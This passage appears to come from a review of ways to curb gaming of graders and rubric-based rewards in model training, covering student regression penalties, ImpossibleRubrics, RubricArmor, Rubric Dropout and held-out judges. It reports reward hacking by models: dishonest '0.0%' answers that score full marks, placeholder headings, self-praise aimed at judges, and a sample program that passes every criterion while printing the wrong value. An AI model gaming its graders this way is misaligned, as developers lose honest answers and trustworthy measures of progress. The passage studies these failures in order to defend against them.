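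Another approach is to let students submit as often as they like but penalise them when their score falls. Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues (2021), in *STOP THE (AUTOGRADER) INSANITY*, tried this in a third-year software engineering course at the University of British Columbia, where students worked in pairs. Each time a pair's score fell, their maximum possible grade permanently dropped by half that amount. A fall from 89 to 87, for example, limited the final grade to 99. The instructors forgave each pair's worst fall.

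| | Semester without penalties (163 pairs) | Semester with penalties (137 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average submissions per pair | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Pairs whose score fell at least once | 46% | 6.5% |
| Median grade | 97% | 96% |
| Mean grade | 92% | 82% |

In a survey, 83 of 241 students said they had tested their own code more because of the penalties, and 50 mentioned stress. The median grade barely changed, but the mean fell by ten points. Some groups stopped at 90% to 95% to avoid risking a penalty, and one waited so long to submit that it missed the deadline. Baniassad and colleagues suspect that trial and error had inflated the earlier grades, though they call this conjecture. The lower mean could equally have come from students handing in work that was less complete. The researchers couldn't check whether students' own tests had improved, because many students no longer submitted them.

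The halving of submissions is probably an overestimate too. In the first semester, the count included uploads that students made just to share code with their partners. In the second, students could also try their code on a separate set of basic tests.

*Evaluation of Submission Limits and Regression Penalties to Improve Student Behavior* (2023) compared submission limits with penalties for falling scores in a study of 224 students in a database course. For the midterm, each student was randomly given either a limit on submissions or unlimited submissions with the penalties. Both policies reduced behaviour such as trial-and-error guessing by up to 85%, and students preferred the limit. The students who had neither policy took the course in a different semester, so only the comparison between the two policies was randomized.

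A developer can set similar limits for an agent working on a single task. These limits are of little use in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from thousands of scored attempts.

### Rubrics written by language models

Training a model on open-ended questions usually requires a separate rubric for each question, and developers often have a language model write them. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how easily another model could exploit such rubrics. They wrote 169 questions that each demand a conclusion, where an honest answer has to say that the supplied evidence doesn't support it.

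One question calls for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the supplied documents report no trials of prevention. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for answering "0.0%", on the grounds that the absence of trials meant the probability was zero. A second model read the rubric, answered 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

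Qin and colleagues counted a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. On 150 of the questions, 8% of Claude Opus 5's rubrics and 26% of GPT-5.4-mini's were exploited, with nine other models in between. On 45 questions chosen because other rubrics had already failed on them, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%.

Telling the models to write rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. On the 45 hard questions, Opus 5's rate fell from 36% to 22% and Sonnet 5's from 67% to 49%, though only Sonnet's drop was clearly larger than chance would explain.

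The rates depend heavily on which model decides whether an answer is dishonest. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, 15 rubrics counted as exploited when Opus 5 was the judge, 30 when it was Gemini 3.8 Flash and 34 when it was GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacking model could also read the rubric, which a model in training usually can't. The results therefore show which dishonest answers a rubric would reward, but a model in training might take much longer to find them.

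### Attacking a rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, repair rubrics by testing them against answers written to game them. In their method, RubricArmor, a language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If a separate grader gives the answer full marks and a quality judge confirms that the defect matters, another model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the change. The loop runs for up to seven rounds and ends early after three without an accepted revision.

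The rainfall rubric would fail its first attack. A program could keep the right total and count, and then end like this:

```python
average = total / count
print((smallest + largest) / 2)
```

The program gets 10 out of 10 because none of the five criteria specifies what it has to print. Requiring it to print the result of the division would fix this.

The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best rival method. The figure was 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects, without writing an answer that contained them. The rubrics hardly grew longer, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than additional ones.

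Each rubric takes many model calls, but the developer makes them only once, before training. A bigger concern is that one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, served as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a defect it can't recognise could survive every round. Judges disagreed widely in *ImpossibleRubrics*, which suggests that the choice of quality judge matters a lot.

### Changing the rubric during training

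A model that finds an easy way to meet a criterion earns credit for it at every training step. It might learn to open every answer with a bulleted summary, for example, because many rubrics ask for a well-organised answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, make that credit less dependable. At each step, they leave out a random share of the criteria and calculate the reward from the rest:

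*R* = Σ*m*ₖ*w*ₖ*g*ₖ / Σ*m*ₖ*w*ₖ

Here *m*ₖ is 1 if criterion *k* stays in and 0 if it is left out. As before, *w*ₖ is the criterion's weight and *g*ₖ is the judge's verdict on it. At least three criteria stay in. All 16 attempts at a question are graded on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

When dropout leaves out half the criteria, the summary still earns credit for organisation about half the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues show that, on average, dropout shrinks every answer's lead over its group by the same factor, which has no effect once the training procedure rescales the scores. Dropout also adds noise, with the most going to answers that lead because of a single criterion. This may make one-criterion tricks harder to learn than general improvements, but the researchers offer it only as an intuition.

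They trained models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge with no influence on training, graded answers to separate test questions. These are the results for the largest model:

| Subject and share left out | Best score from the stronger judge | Average score, steps 400–600 | Criteria wrongly credited, steps 400–600 |
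|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medicine, about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Science, none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science, about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

A criterion is "wrongly credited" when the training judge accepts it and the stronger judge rejects it. Dropout needs no extra calls to the judge, but dropping too many criteria hurts performance. With about 60% of them removed, the medical model did slightly worse than with no dropout.

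Most of these results come from one run each. When the researchers repeated 50% dropout with the 4-billion-parameter medical model, its late average was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The gains of one to three points in medicine could therefore be chance. The seven-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, although it also comes from one run.

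A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and leaves them out together. If two criteria reward the same thing, dropping each independently with a 50% chance removes both a quarter of the time, while dropping them as a block removes both half the time. Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in six comparisons, but the 2.8 comes from comparing it with the weaker of the two repeated runs.

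Other methods revise the rubric during training. Mahmoud and colleagues cite one from 2025 that does so by comparing pairs of answers. If answers about sprained ankles started to include irrelevant facts, the comparison could lead to a new criterion that penalizes such facts. But a judge that prefers long answers might miss the problem. Changing the rubric also changes what a score means, so the developer needs a fixed outside test to know whether the model is improving.

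### Penalising errors

Developers can also give more weight to criteria that penalise false or irrelevant claims. The ankle rubric gives 5 points for advising rest and elevation, 3 for saying when to see a doctor, and 2 for saying nothing false. The table shows the effect of raising the last weight from 2 to 8.

| Answer | Reward with a weight of 2 | Reward with a weight of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives both pieces of advice and makes a false claim | 0.80 | 0.50 |
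| Advises rest and raising, says nothing false | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Blank | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The heavier penalty ranks the accurate answer first, but it also gives a blank page the same score as a complete answer with one false claim. The judge also has to determine whether each claim is true, which is harder than checking whether the answer mentions a doctor.

Some penalties target known tricks, so someone has to notice a trick before writing a criterion for it. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models added long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge, and the earlier researchers proposed criteria against this. Mahmoud and colleagues leave both penalties and updated rubrics to future experiments, so it isn't known how much either would have reduced the gaming they found.

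### Judges kept out of training

In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, the stronger judge cost about 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so it was too expensive for scoring every attempt but affordable for occasional checks. Its scores can be useful even if they are consistently too high or too low, because a constant bias can't make them fall while the training judge's scores rise. That pattern is therefore a good reason to suspect gaming.

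Developers can also use the checks to decide when to stop training. Without dropout, the science model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 67.5 near step 200, while the model trained with dropout had fallen to about 53 by step 600. Stopping the first model at its peak would have been better than training the second to the end. But choosing the highest-scoring of 30 checkpoints also favours those the judge mistakenly overrates, so a developer should confirm the choice with different questions and preferably a different judge.

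Finding what a rubric leaves out takes a grader who doesn't see the rubric, not a stronger judge who uses it. One panel preferred Mahmoud and colleagues' trained medical model when grading with the rubric, then preferred the untrained model when grading without it.

### A stopping signal from the model itself

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no outside judge, the *self-internalization gap*. They show the model a question together with its rubric and have it write ten answers. Then they calculate how probable the model finds each answer with the rubric in view and without it. The gap is

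Δ = average of [ℓ(answer | question) − ℓ(answer | question and rubric)]

where ℓ is the average logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word), and the outer average covers all the answers to 300 questions. If an answer's average is −1.4 without the rubric and −1.0 with it, the difference is −0.4, which means that hiding the rubric makes a typical token about two-thirds as probable (*e*⁻⁰·⁴ ≈ 0.67). A gap near zero means that the model already writes, without seeing the rubric, much as it would if it could see it.

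In the two runs with a weak training judge, the gap moved towards zero until partway through training, then levelled off or moved back. The weak judge's own scores kept rising until about the end, so they could not show when to stop training. Across all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the point where the panel of stronger judges gave its highest reward, which makes it a useful but imprecise guide to that point. The gap and the panel's reward also correlated at 0.91 to 0.97, though two measures that both rise for much of a run will correlate strongly anyway.

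Each check requires generating 3,000 new answers and calculating their probabilities twice. Its main weakness is that the gap measures how well the model has learned the rubric, including the rubric's faults. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, so a developer relying on it would have kept training. Yet that run produced the long, less accurate answers that the panel disliked when it judged without the rubric.

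### Better answers or slower gaming

Dropout seems mainly to slow the decline. The best scores with and without it were close, and both models got worse afterwards. When the researchers extended training to about twice the length of the dataset, the model with dropout stayed ahead.

Late in training, the large science model gave more substantive answers with dropout than without it. At step 600, the training judge accepted similar shares of the criteria, 88.3% with dropout and 89.5% without, but the stronger judge accepted 53.4% with dropout and 46.0% without. The difference was largest on criteria that required a comparison, where the stronger judge accepted 55.9% with dropout and 41.9% without. Without dropout, the model had relied on repeated headings and placeholder lists.

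There is better evidence that RubricArmor improves the answers themselves. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained three small models with different rubrics and compared their answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that adjusts for answer length. The 3-billion-parameter model won 24.3% of comparisons after training with repaired rubrics, 18.2% after training with rubrics written in one go, and 15.6% before training. For a newer 4-billion-parameter model, the repaired rubrics added only 0.7 points over those written in one go. The study didn't track false credit during training, and the researchers say their evidence is indirect that the method reduces reward hacking.

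All the models trained in these rubric experiments had 32 billion parameters or fewer, far from today's frontier models, and language models graded the results. If two judges share a mistaken preference, a model that learns to satisfy one may also score well with the other, as apparently happened on Arena-Hard with the model that learned to praise itself. When people checked some of the answers from the Rubric Reward Model experiment, the improvement in reasoning looked smaller than it had in Gemini's grading.
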